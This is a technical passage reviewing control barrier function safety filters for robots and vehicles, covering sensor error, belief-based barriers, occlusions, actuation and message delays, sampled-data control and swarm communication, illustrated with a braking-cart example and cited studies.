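Here the drift is dh/dt at zero input, and a positive γᵢ gives agent i more than an equal share. For the two oncoming carts with a gap of 40 m and α(h) = h, an equal share is 2 m/s² of braking for each cart. Setting γ to 2 m/s for this cart and −2 m/s for the other changes the shares to 3 and 1 m/s². As with designed shares, h stays nonnegative if every agent satisfies its own inequality.

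If the oncoming driver does not brake, this guarantee no longer holds. Even if this cart immediately brakes fully and then reverses, the carts collide at a closing speed of almost 10 m/s.

Cosner and colleagues learn the adjustments from real driving data, assuming that drivers pursue unknown goals while respecting the inequality for some γ. The data do not show whether a driver braked to avoid a collision or because the driver wanted to slow down. Training penalises violations of the inequality and of the condition on the sum but does not rule them out, so the learned shares may not satisfy the theorem's premises.

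Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired action. Their model computes all the agents' inputs together by minimising Σᵢ γᵢ|uᵢ − uᵢ,des|² subject to the joint barrier condition, so a larger weight γᵢ means less responsibility. If the desired action of both carts is to coast when the gap is 40 m, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the first cart brakes at 1 m/s² and the second at 3 m/s².

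The researchers fitted the weights to recordings from a driving simulator in which two people had to swap lanes within a short distance. The drivers' desired actions were unknown, so they used a handwritten rule in their place. In the fitted model, a slower car usually yields to a faster one coming from behind. For pairs that started side by side at the same speed, the model gave both drivers equal responsibility everywhere, because the data did not favour either one.

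Such an average can be misleading. If half of all oncoming drivers brake at 4 m/s² and the other half do not brake, the average is 2 m/s², but no driver brakes at that rate. A filter that assumes 2 m/s² overestimates the braking in half of all encounters, because the oncoming driver does not brake.

In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) therefore predict a probability distribution over the weights. A neural network takes up to three seconds of motion for up to six vehicles and produces several possible sets of weights. An optimisation layer converts each set into accelerations, which are compared with the recorded ones during training. On artificial data, the network recovered a distribution in which either of two agents might take most of the responsibility.

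The real data came from five minutes of drone footage of one intersection. Nobody can label a driver's true responsibility, so the researchers tested the weights by predicting the vehicles' paths one second ahead with them. They compared five ways of restricting the weights against two baselines, a network that predicts accelerations directly and a rule that every driver aims for 10 m/s.

| Prediction method | Average error | Errors above 1 m |
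|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.14 m | 1.3% |
| Responsibility models | 0.18–0.22 m | 8.7–10.1% |
| Desired speed only | 0.41 m | 49.3% |

The weights therefore explain much of what the drivers did. Direct prediction is more accurate, but the weights add an interpretation. In one scene, for example, the model gave more responsibility to a car that had reached the intersection later than another car. Most vehicles kept a constant speed, and two of the five versions learned to give all drivers the same weight in every scene. With 32 samples, a prediction took almost half a second, which is slow for a safety filter.

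Neither model guarantees the behaviour it describes, because both include a slack variable that lets the predicted actions violate the barrier condition. The 2024 paper considers this unproblematic because its aim is to analyse behaviour, not to control a vehicle. A filter could use the probabilistic model more cautiously by assuming only as much braking as, say, 99% of drivers supply. But drivers may brake less for a car that always gives way, so the filter could change the behaviour it relies on.

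## Safety from imperfect sensor readings

A filter that accounts for an oncoming cart's worst-case motion still needs the cart's position, which sensors measure only approximately. A camera's distance measurement may be off by half a metre, and a wheel sensor gives the wrong speed when the wheel slips. The controller therefore uses an estimate ŝ of the true state s. If engineers have a bound on the error in each state variable, they can define an error set containing every state within those bounds of ŝ. The true state is in this set if the bounds are valid.

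Suppose the cart's readings can be off by 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. At a reading of 12 m and 12 m/s, the nominal filter computes h = 0 and brakes fully, which is right for a cart in that state. But the cart may actually be 11.5 m from the wall and moving at 12.5 m/s, in which case it hits the wall at 4.3 m/s. The cart needs 13 m to stop from 12.5 m/s, and the reading may overstate the distance by 0.5 m, so the measured distance must be at least 13.5 m when full braking starts. The speed error accounts for two thirds of the extra 1.5 m because it adds up over the two seconds of braking.

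### A barrier condition for the whole error set

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the sensor error into the barrier condition. At the true state, the condition has the form

a(s) + b(s)u ≥ 0,

where b(s) is the effect of the input on dh/dt, and a(s) is dh/dt at zero input plus α(h). The filter can compute a and b only at ŝ. Let r be the largest possible distance between s and ŝ, and let L_a and L_b be Lipschitz constants of a and b. Then a(s) is at least a(ŝ) − L_a r, and b(s)u is at least b(ŝ)u − L_b r‖u‖. The measurement-robust condition requires

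a(ŝ) + b(ŝ)u − L_a r − L_b r‖u‖ ≥ 0.

Any input that satisfies the modified condition also satisfies the original one at the true state. Because of the term with ‖u‖, the filter has to solve a second-order cone program, as it did for brakes of uncertain strength.

That term can also rule out strong action. For the cart, b is v/6, so a speed error of 0.5 m/s makes b uncertain by 0.083. At a measured 12 m/s, b is 2 and the uncertainty hardly matters. At a measured 0.3 m/s, b is 0.05, which is less than its uncertainty, so each extra 1 m/s² of braking lowers the left side by 0.033. If the measured distance is 1.5 m, the condition forbids braking harder than 4.4 m/s², even with the exact worst value of a in place of the Lipschitz bound. If it is 1.2 m, no command satisfies the condition.

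The cart is in no danger at 1.2 m because it is at least 0.7 m from the wall, moves at no more than 0.8 m/s and can stop within 6 cm. Full braking satisfies the original condition at every state in the error set. The difficulty comes from the Lipschitz bound, which allows for a negative b that no state of the cart has.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines the measurement-robust barrier condition with backup policies and tests it on a Segway that estimates its state with a stereo camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a margin that engineers can design without knowing how large the error is, but a margin chosen in advance can be too small for the errors that occur.

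### When the possible states need opposite commands

A filter can avoid Lipschitz bounds by testing the original condition at every state in the error set. This works well for the cart because braking harder is not worse in any of those states. But if a robot's sensors cannot distinguish an obstacle slightly to its left from one slightly to its right, there may be no command that is safe in both cases.

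Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give the example dx/dt = x + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the barrier condition is 1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0. If the estimate of x is zero and the error can be as large as 0.7 in either direction, x = 0.7 requires u to be at most −0.34, while x = −0.7 requires u to be at least 0.34. No u satisfies both, even if its size is unlimited.

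A filter that is feasible now can also steer the system into a state where no safe input exists. In a second example, a system with two state variables must stay outside an oval, and each variable is measured with an error of up to 0.5. A filter that tested the whole error set and used the smallest sufficient input led several simulated runs into such states. No measurement-robust barrier exists for errors of this size.

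Nanayakkara and colleagues add a second barrier, h₂ = b(s) − 0.1, which keeps the effect of the input on h positive. In the example, the input always raises h₂, so a large enough input satisfies both conditions for every state in the error set. A mirrored version covers starting states where b is negative. In effect, the robot stays on one side of the obstacle from a point where its sensor readings still show which side that is. In simulations with random errors, the system then avoided both the oval and the states without a solution.

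If b₂, the effect of the input on h₂, can also change sign, a third barrier keeps b₂ positive, and so on. For a polynomial h and an input whose effect on the state is constant, this sequence of barriers always ends, but the resulting conditions may still conflict. The theorem covers keeping the state outside a strongly convex region such as the oval, but not keeping it inside the interval from −1 to 1. It also assumes a single input without actuator limits.

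### Margins between the two extremes

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found the same indecision in simulation. Filters that tested the whole error set hesitated in front of obstacles, while filters that added a margin at the estimate caused more collisions as the errors grew. Their compromise takes the worst value of a over the error set but evaluates b only at the estimate:

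min over s in the error set of a(s) + b(ŝ)u ≥ 0.

The filter can then choose a side. This condition covers every error except (b(s) − b(ŝ))u, so it does not guarantee safety on its own. After choosing u, the filter can compute the worst value of that error. If the spare margin in the inequality exceeds that value, the original condition holds at the true state.

A second version, which has no safety guarantee, replaces the minimisation with a neural network that predicts the margin from the estimate and the error bounds. The network first learns to imitate the computed margin. Further training on simulated runs then shrinks the margin where it is larger than necessary.

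In 1,000 simulations, Rober and colleagues flew a quadrotor with twelve state variables past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. The table gives the results at an error level of 0.3, slightly more than the obstacle's radius.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0 | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, smaller setting | 15.5% | 0 | 0.51 ms |
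| Fixed margin, larger setting | 3.8% | 0 | 0.59 ms |
| Test of the whole error set | 0 | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst a, b at the estimate | 0 | 0 | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 | 0.57 ms |

The researchers also ran the learned filter on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers also shifted its position estimate sideways by 15 cm. The standard filter let the robot enter an obstacle's keep-out zone in three of ten trials, and the learned filter in none. With only ten trials, the learned filter's failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also measured the drift beforehand and set the error bounds to cover it.

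### Estimators that limit their own error

An error bound need not stay fixed, because each new reading adds information. An observer predicts the state with the model, then corrects the prediction by part of the difference between the actual and the expected reading. For a linear system ds/dt = As + Bu with readings Cs plus noise of at most n, and a correction gain G, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use the bound

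‖s − ŝ‖ ≤ r₀‖e^(Λt)‖ + n ∫₀ᵗ ‖e^(Λx)G‖ dx, with Λ = A − GC.

The first term is the initial error r₀, which fades if engineers choose G well. The second is the error that the noise keeps adding. In one simulation of a system with the cart's equations, sensors measure only position, with noise of up to 0.02. The bound falls from 0.2 at the start to about 0.04.

The filter must then verify that the actuators can keep the true state safe. It simulates the backup policy from the estimate and surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The tube must avoid failure states and end in a small set where the backup policy can hold the system using estimates alone. For the cart, the distance error in the tube grows from 0.5 m to 1.5 m during a two-second stop. For nonlinear systems, the general bound on the tube's width grows exponentially with time, so the method may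 need a short horizon or a backup policy that brings nearby paths closer together.

If the optimization for the nearest safe input has no solution, the controller applies the backup policy, which respects the actuator limits. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that this controller keeps the true state safe if the dynamics are exact and the error bound is valid. They tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that had to keep its spin below 0.1 rad/s with a maximum torque of 0.03 N·m about each axis. The new filter kept the spacecraft within the spin limit, while an ordinary backup filter that treated the estimated state as exact did not.

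Other observers compute the set of possible states directly, by moving the previous set forward with the model and keeping only the states that agree with the new reading. Suppose the cart's sensors read 20 m and 12 m/s, and the cart then coasts for a tenth of a second. The model then gives a distance to the wall of between 18.25 m and 19.35 m. A new reading of 19 m allows 18.5 m to 19.5 m, so the cart must be between 18.5 m and 19.35 m from the wall. If the new reading were 20 m, the two ranges would not overlap, which would prove that the model or one of the bounds is wrong, although either can also be wrong when the ranges do overlap.

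### Beliefs in place of bounds

Many sensor errors have no strict limit, only a distribution. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator in robotics, therefore computes a belief, which consists of a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the state. Belief barrier functions, which Vahs and colleagues introduced in 2023, apply the barrier condition to the belief. For a linear requirement cᵀs ≥ q, the barrier is

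cᵀμ − q − k√(cᵀΣc).

The permitted risk determines the factor k. With a normal distribution and a risk of 0.1%, k is 3.37, which keeps the average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes safe. If the distance estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the mean distance must be at least 0.67 m. Limiting only the probability of failure to 0.1% would require 0.62 m.

The belief changes abruptly when a sensor reading arrives, so a single reading can move it out of the safe region. Vahs and colleagues bound the probability of this for one update, but the risk accumulates over a run.

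The belief can also be wrong. Standard Kalman filters assume that sensor errors average to zero and do not depend on the state, but a camera's error often grows with distance. In *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) use a Kalman filter that accounts for errors proportional to the reading. They simulated a sensor whose readings were 10% too large on average. In the first test, a system had to approach a target at 6 without passing a limit at 5. With the standard filter, the system stopped at 4.64 because it seemed closer to the limit than it was. With the new filter, it reached 4.96.

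The same error would be dangerous for the cart, whose sensor measures the remaining distance to the wall. If the sensor read 12 m, the wall would be 10.9 m away, and a cart moving at 12 m/s would hit it at 3.6 m/s even under full braking. In Walia and colleagues' second test, a vehicle followed a wave-shaped path between two limits. About 14% of runs failed with the standard estimator, and none failed with the new one. The new estimator used the same noise model as the simulation. Readings arrived only once every ten seconds, which exaggerated the effect of each update.

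Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, combine sensor noise with random disturbances in the motion. Their filter requires

E[h(s_{k+1})] − β·SD[h(s_{k+1})] ≥ κE[h(s_k)],

where the averages and the standard deviation SD refer to the current belief and β sets the degree of caution. They bound the risk of leaving the safe set within K steps by

exp(−(m − κ^(−K)η)²/(2V)) + Σ exp(−η²/(2τ²)).

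The first term covers runs in which the estimated h falls from its initial value m to a threshold η. V adds up the variances of the changes that new readings make to the estimate, each scaled by a power of 1/κ. The second term covers runs in which the estimate stays above η but is wrong by at least η. τ describes the typical estimation error. The sum runs over all time steps.

Suppose m is 2 metres, each reading typically shifts the estimated margin by 5 cm, and τ is 10 cm. With the best choice of η, the bound for 100 steps is about 1.1% for κ = 1, but it rises to 63% if the filter lets h shrink by 1% per step. Letting h shrink also greatly weakens the bound for perfect sensors. The bound does not include the caution factor β, although a larger β made simulated runs safer.

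Lin and Egerstedt compared three ways of planning paths through a dense field of obstacles, with 500 trials each. Their method produced safe paths in 99.0% of trials and always reached the goal. Planning with a condition on only the average of h also always reached the goal, but only 69.0% of the paths were safe. Planning with a condition on the probability that h stays high enough produced safe paths in 95.8% of trials but reached the goal in only 12.6%. They also extended their method to a robot's full pose (its position and orientation). Orientations do not add like ordinary numbers, since 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, so the calculation uses Lie groups, the mathematical spaces that describe rotations and rigid motions. One application is moving a rigid body through a slit.

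### Whether the error bound is true

Van Wijk and colleagues derive the bound on the estimate's error for their linear example but assume one for the spacecraft. The assumed bound falls to 0.003 rad/s, while the gyroscope's error can be 0.01 rad/s. If the gyroscope's error were a constant bias, more readings would not remove it, and the estimate's error could settle at about three times the assumed bound.

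Guarantees are harder to prove when a learned network estimates the state from images. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) proves them using densely sampled training states. As with a learned residual, a bound between the samples requires smoothness. The image must change smoothly with the state, and the estimate with the image. Dense samples of the state do not cover changes in the image that can occur while the state stays the same, such as those caused by low sun or a new poster on the wall.

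*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) estimates the extra uncertainty caused by images unlike the training data and adapts the filter to it. Walia and colleagues' noise model excludes errors caused by lighting and blocked views.

A detector can also miss an object, which leaves the filter with no estimate to put a bound around and no barrier for that object. Engineers who measure position errors only for detected objects learn nothing about this risk. They could include it by counting a miss as an infinite error during conformal calibration. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, the bound stays finite if at most four runs contain a miss. It then covers 95% of new runs on average, but in the others the robot may drive straight at an object it has not detected. Taking more images may not help, because a detector that misses a grey box against a grey wall in one image may miss it in every image.

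### Obstacles hidden from view

A filter that considers only detected obstacles treats hidden space as empty. To guarantee safety near a blind corner, engineers have to make assumptions about any hidden obstacle, such as where it could be and how fast it could move. In the reachability game, the opponent may then start anywhere out of sight.

Suppose the cart approaches a corner at 12 m/s with exact sensors. The clear distance it needs depends on what the corner may hide.

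| Worst hidden object | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary box | 12 m |
| Person walking toward the cart at 2 m/s | 16 m |
| Cart approaching at 12 m/s without braking | 36 m |

These distances guarantee only that the cart has stopped before contact. A person can still walk into it, and the other cart will hit it unless it backs away. If the cart can see only 3 m ahead and a person may step out at 2 m/s, it must slow to 4.3 m/s.

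The clear distance can also shrink suddenly, for example when a van pulls in front of the camera. If the filter treated everything behind the van as possibly occupied, a cart at 12 m/s could immediately lose its guarantee. The filter can avoid this by storing which space was clear before the van blocked the view. If people move at no more than 2 m/s, they can be at most 1 m inside the edges of that space half a second later. The filter can still treat the rest as clear, just as an observer moves a set of possible states forward in time.

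This still assumes that the sensor detects every obstacle in the space it reports as clear. A laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, causing the scanner to report the space behind it as free.

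## Delay and sampling

Even an exact sensor reading is out of date by the time the controller uses it, and a command has no effect until the actuators respond. A cart moving at 12 m/s travels 1.2 m in a tenth of a second, so a delay of that length can matter more than a sensor error of half a metre. Delay enters a control system in five ways.

| Kind | What is late | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation (input) delay | The effect of a command | Brakes respond 0.2 s after the signal |
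| Measurement delay | The reading | A camera image is 0.1 s old when the filter uses it |
| Delay inside the dynamics | The influence of the machine's own past | A cutting tool meets the surface it left one turn earlier |
| Message delay | Another agent's state | The other cart's position is 0.1 s old |
| Hold interval | The next command | A digital controller sends a new command every 0.1 s |

### Commands already on their way

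Suppose that the cart's brakes respond 0.2 s after each command. During that time the cart obeys commands that the controller has already sent and cannot recall. Distance and speed no longer determine what the cart will do, so the true state also includes these pending commands. For a cart at 12 m/s, they change the distance it needs to stop:

| Pending command | Travel during the delay | Speed after the delay | Distance needed |
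|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 2.28 m | 10.8 m/s | 12.0 m |
| None (coasting) | 2.40 m | 12.0 m/s | 14.4 m |
| Full acceleration | 2.52 m | 13.2 m/s | 17.0 m |

A controller that sends a command every 0.05 s has four commands pending. Including them in the cart's state increases it from two numbers to six, which is about the most that a reachability grid can handle.

A filter that ignores the delay may still work, depending on α. With α(h) = 4h, the filter first intervenes when a coasting cart is 15 m from the wall. The brakes begin to respond at 12.6 m, and the cart hits the wall at about 3.3 m/s. With α(h) = h, the filter intervenes at 24 m, and the cart stays safe despite the delay. So a successful test with a cautious α does not show that the filter handles delay correctly.

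### Predictor feedback

The usual remedy is to choose each command for the state in which it will take effect. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, combine this method, called predictor feedback, with barrier functions. For an input delay τ, the filter repeats four steps:

1. Measure the present state s.
2. Integrate the model forward over τ seconds, using the commands already sent. The result is the predicted state s_p.
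3. Choose the nearest input u that satisfies the barrier condition at s_p.
4. Send u and store it for later predictions.

If the cart is 20 m from the wall at 12 m/s with no command pending, its predicted state is 17.6 m from the wall at 12 m/s. With α(h) = h, the filter then requires braking at 3.2 m/s², compared with 2 m/s² without delay. If full acceleration is pending, the predicted state is 17.48 m from the wall at 13.2 m/s, and the filter requires braking at about 4.7 m/s².

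The predicted state obeys the original delay-free dynamics, so the original barrier theorem applies to it. Engineers can keep the same h or value function and need no extra grid axes for the pending commands. The theorem now also requires that the commands already pending at the start keep the system safe for the first τ seconds, because no filter can change what happens in that time.

Measurement delay has the same remedy. If the reading is 0.1 s old and the brakes take another 0.2 s, the prediction starts at the time of the reading and covers 0.3 s.

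### How model errors grow during the prediction

Without delay, the filter uses the model only to calculate how fast h is changing now. A predictor also has to integrate the model, so errors accumulate. Suppose that the learned model's rate of change is wrong by at most ε, and let L be the model's Lipschitz constant. If the predicted state is off by r, the model adds up to Lr of further error per second, because it calculates the rate of change at the wrong state. So dr/dt ≤ Lr + ε, and after a delay τ

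r ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

For a short delay this bound is about ετ, and for a long one it grows exponentially. The cart has L = 1 per second, so with ε = 1.5 m/s² the bound is 0.33 after 0.2 s and 2.6 after one second, for distance and speed errors combined. With L = 5 per second, the bound is 0.52 after 0.2 s but 44 after one second. L describes the learned model, which engineers can analyse, so the unknown true dynamics affect the bound only through ε.

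The residual also acts on the cart before the brakes respond. If it pushes toward the wall at 1.5 m/s², a cart coasting at 12 m/s reaches 12.3 m/s during the 0.2 s delay and needs 19.2 m in total to stop. This is more than the 18.4 m found by adding 2.4 m of coasting at a constant 12 m/s to the 16 m stopping distance with the residual but no delay.

Molnar and colleagues turn a bound on the prediction error into a margin, as the measurement-robust condition does for sensor errors. They also predict the motion of other road users. In a simulation with a one-second delay, an automated car followed a human driver, using predictions based on the driver holding a constant speed. The car stayed safe until the driver braked at 2 m/s². A filter that allowed for braking at up to 2.5 m/s² added margins of 2.5 m/s for the driver's speed and 1.25 m for the driver's position, and it kept the car safe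 throughout.

### When the delay itself is uncertain

A predictor needs an accurate value of τ. Suppose a filter uses τ = 0.2 s and lets the cart coast until it is 14.4 m from the wall before commanding full braking. If the actual delay is 0.3 s, the cart hits the wall at 3.8 m/s.

In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) treat such mistakes as a disturbance and include actuator limits in the proof. Their controller chooses how fast the command changes, so the command becomes part of the state. A limit on its size can then be written as a barrier, for example u_max² − u². A second barrier keeps the predicted state safe. The filter makes the smallest correction to the command's rate of change that satisfies both conditions.

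The two conditions can conflict only if they constrain the correction in exactly opposite directions. With a single input, one condition then sets a lower limit on the correction and the other an upper limit, and a correction satisfying both exists when the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. Kiss and colleagues derive the corresponding exact condition for several inputs. Margins for prediction errors tighten both limits, so two compatible barriers may conflict once margins are added.

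The safety theorem assumes that prediction errors alter the command's rate of change by at most δ. If the margin at the boundary is large enough to offset δ, the system stays in the safe set. Otherwise, it stays in a larger set that grows with δ. Both results require the compatibility condition to hold and the initial pending commands to be safe.

Kiss and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s behind another at 14 m/s, with a delay of 1.2 s. Without a predictor, the car violated both its distance and acceleration limits. With an exact predictor, it behaved as it would without delay. With the predictor set for a delay of only 0.6 s, the car violated the distance limit, but adding the margins kept it within both limits.

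The example does not show that the filter always has a solution. Kiss and colleagues argue that the stopping-distance term in the barrier shrinks the region of possible conflict, but their formula for its derivative has a sign error. With the correct sign, the two conditions act in opposite directions whenever the car brakes while approaching a slower one, so the compatibility condition must be checked at all those states.

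Another approach leaves the delay out of its calculations. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) predict the result of holding a candidate input constant for several steps, and require h at the end of this horizon to be at least a fixed fraction of its present value. If the horizon is longer than the delay, a late command still has time to affect h before the horizon ends.

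They tested this on a system with the cart's equations, one-second steps and an unmodelled delay of one step. The system exceeded its limits with a horizon of one step but stayed within them with a horizon of three. In a second simulation, an aircraft with two rotors had to tilt before it could move sideways, and the filter's model omitted this tilt. Horizons of 0.04 s were too short, but 0.1 s horizontally and 0.4 s vertically were enough.

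The proof covers a linear system that holds each input for the whole horizon. The simulated controllers chose a new input at every step, and the equations in the proof contain no delay, so the evidence that the delayed systems are safe comes from the simulations. The filter also sets no limits on the input. Choosing a long enough horizon still requires an upper estimate of the delay.

### Dynamics that depend on the past

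In some systems the delay is part of the dynamics. A metal-cutting tool vibrates because the thickness of the chip depends on the surface left by the previous turn. The number of people falling ill today depends on infections several days ago. Message delays create a similar dependence on the past in a team of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) models each agent's next state as dependent on its neighbours' past states.

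The state of such a system is its whole history over the last τ seconds. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the function h with a functional H, which assigns a number to each such history. The safe set contains the histories with H ≥ 0, and the condition keeps its usual form, dH/dt ≥ −α(H).

For example, let dx/dt = x(t − τ) + u, with the requirement that x stay below 1. With H = 1 − x(t) and α(H) = H, the filter requires

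u ≤ 1 − x(t) − x(t − τ).

When x is 0.5 now, u can be at most 0.5 if x was zero τ seconds ago, but at most −0.4 if x was 0.9. A filter that uses only the present value would set the same limit on u in both cases.

The safety requirement can also refer to the past. A limit of 1 on how much x rises over τ seconds gives H = 1 − x(t) + x(t − τ). Its rate of change includes the rate at which x was changing τ seconds ago, which the controller can look up in its records. A limit on the average of x over the last second has relative degree two, because the input must change x before the average changes. No controller can enforce a requirement on x(t − τ) alone, because the current input cannot affect a past value. The theorem assumes exact dynamics and places no limits on the input.

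### Between two updates

A digital controller calculates a command and holds it for a time step T before calculating the next one. The barrier theorem requires its condition to hold at every moment, but the controller checks it only when it calculates a new command.

Suppose the cart's filter uses α(h) = 10h and updates every 0.1 s. When the cart is 14.4 m from the wall and moving toward it at 12 m/s, h is 2.4 m and the condition allows full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the cart is 13.17 m from the wall, moving at 12.6 m/s, and needs 13.23 m to stop. It can no longer avoid the wall, even though it satisfied the condition at the last update.

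Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive margins for the motion between updates. One of them bounds how far the state can move and how much the terms of the condition can change over that distance. With Δ for the highest speed at which the state can change and l for the sum of the terms' Lipschitz constants, this margin is lTΔ. A less conservative version bounds how quickly dh/dt itself can fall. If it falls by at most η per second, the filter requires

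dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

At time x after the update, h is at least h + x·dh/dt − ½ηx², where h and dh/dt in the bound are their values at the update. The bound is a downward-opening parabola in x. It is nonnegative at x = 0, and the condition makes it nonnegative at x = T, so it is nonnegative in between.

For the cart, η is 12 m/s², reached under full acceleration, so the margin is 0.6 m/s. In the example above, the filter would limit acceleration to 5.7 m/s² and h would stay just above zero. With α(h) = 10h and speeds up to 12 m/s, the margin lTΔ stops h from falling below 3.3 m, whereas the margin based on η lets it fall to 0.06 m.

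Breeden and colleagues applied their conditions in simulation to a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation. With these conditions, both completed tasks that were impossible with an earlier margin. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the parabola argument to high-order barriers.

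Engineers can also avoid derivatives or accept a small violation. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves safety at all times without requiring the relative degree. Its condition includes a fixed margin and is checked only at the updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) leaves out the margin and shows that the state stays in a set slightly larger than the safe set if the error from holding the input is small enough. Input delay and sampling often occur together. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) addresses this case with a backup policy.

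### Old positions in a team

Two carts drive toward each other, each at 12 m/s, so the gap between them shrinks by 2.4 m in 0.1 s. They need 24 m to stop if both brake fully. If they start braking when they measure a gap of 24 m, but the measurement is 0.1 s old, the true gap is 21.6 m and they collide at a closing speed of 7.6 m/s. If a cart knows its own current position and only the other cart's position is 0.1 s old, its estimate of the gap is off by 1.2 m.

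Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, allow for everything a neighbour could have done since its last message. The filter assumes that the neighbour kept its last reported velocity, then draws a sphere of radius

½u_maxτ²

around the predicted position, where τ is the age of the message. The neighbour must be inside, because its acceleration never exceeds u_max. With the cart's 6 m/s², the radius is 3 cm after 0.1 s, 3 m after one second and 75 m after five.

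The proof requires that the filter always have a solution and that the barrier condition still hold when a new message changes the prediction. Limiting the age of messages does not ensure either. In the simulations, agents sent a message at least every five seconds, but with their acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s², the sphere's radius would grow to almost 19 m in that time. A second rule usually triggers a message sooner, because an agent must send its state by the time its own sphere, as the neighbour sees it, reaches two thirds of the predicted distance between them.

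This rule cut the number of messages by 77.5% compared with sending at fixed intervals or after large changes of state. In 100 simulated trials of each of three scenarios, no pursuers collided under this rule or any of the other communication rules, but the simulated network was ideal.

### When the network sets the delay

The age of a message often depends on how many agents share the network. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that take turns on one radio channel, each with a 5 ms slot. A full round takes 0.125 s with 25 drones and 0.5 s with 100, so in the larger swarm a drone's data on a neighbour's position can be half a second old.

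The drones' filters had a target distance of 0.7 m between centres, and a distance below 0.3 m counted as a collision. In 250 runs with rounds of up to 125 ms, no drones collided. With rounds of 250 ms, 7% of drones collided in swarms of 25, 48% in swarms of 50 and 95% in swarms of 100. Without delay, no drones collided, even with noisy measurements.

The researchers then predicted each neighbour's current position from its recent broadcasts. The table gives the percentage of drones that collided while flying through a narrow gate.

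| Position used by the filter | 50 drones, 250 ms | 100 drones, 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Last measurement | 48% | 100% |
| Velocity from the last two broadcasts | 84% | 100% |
| Straight line through the last four | 3% | 83% |
| Small neural network | 0 | 9% |
| Measurement without delay | 0 | 0 |

The simplest predictor made matters worse because it estimated velocity from two noisy positions, and the estimate was poor. Prediction can also do harm when the delay is short. With 50 drones and rounds of 125 ms, the neural network caused a few collisions, while the uncorrected filter caused none.

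In the swarm of 50, raising the safety distance from 0.7 m to 0.9 m increased the share of drones that collided from 48% to 72%. The drones crowded in front of the gate had no room for the extra distance, so the filter relaxed its constraints more often.

These simulations drew new measurement noise every 10 ms, but a real receiver keeps the same error until the next broadcast. When the researchers simulated this for 100 drones, 0.2% of the drones already collided at a round length of 75 ms, and 48% collided at 125 ms. The neural network then lost most of its advantage over the straight line.

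### Whether the delay has a limit

Predictor feedback can handle a varying delay if the controller knows when each command will take effect. Molnar and colleagues state their theorem for a constant delay and note that suitable predictors exist for varying delays. Agents that send messages at different times can each track the age of every neighbour's latest message separately, as Book and Bradley's do. This requires time stamps from synchronised clocks. A clock error of 50 ms shifts the estimated position of a cart moving at 12 m/s by 0.6 m.

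Computing time varies too. The latent-space planner of Nath and colleagues took between 0.36 and 0.65 s per step, and the cart travels 3.5 m in the 0.29 s between those times. Engineers can make the delay constant by releasing every command exactly 0.65 s after the measurement. The cart then needs 19.8 m to stop if it starts out coasting. The guarantee still fails if any calculation takes longer than 0.65 s, which can happen even when the average computing time is short.

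If messages can be lost, there may be no limit on how old the receiver's information can get. Suppose a cart sends its position every 0.1 s and the network loses each message with probability 10%, independently of the others. About three times an hour, the network will lose at least four messages in a row, and the receiver's information will become half a second old. Longer gaps are rarer but can be any length. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) observes that earlier safety analyses of delayed systems generally assumed reliable channels. It treats delays and lost packets together, for random systems with polynomial dynamics.

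Engineers can restore a limit with a timeout, for example by making a cart brake fully after 0.3 s without a message. The filter must then ensure, before every message is due, that braking would still be safe if the message never came.
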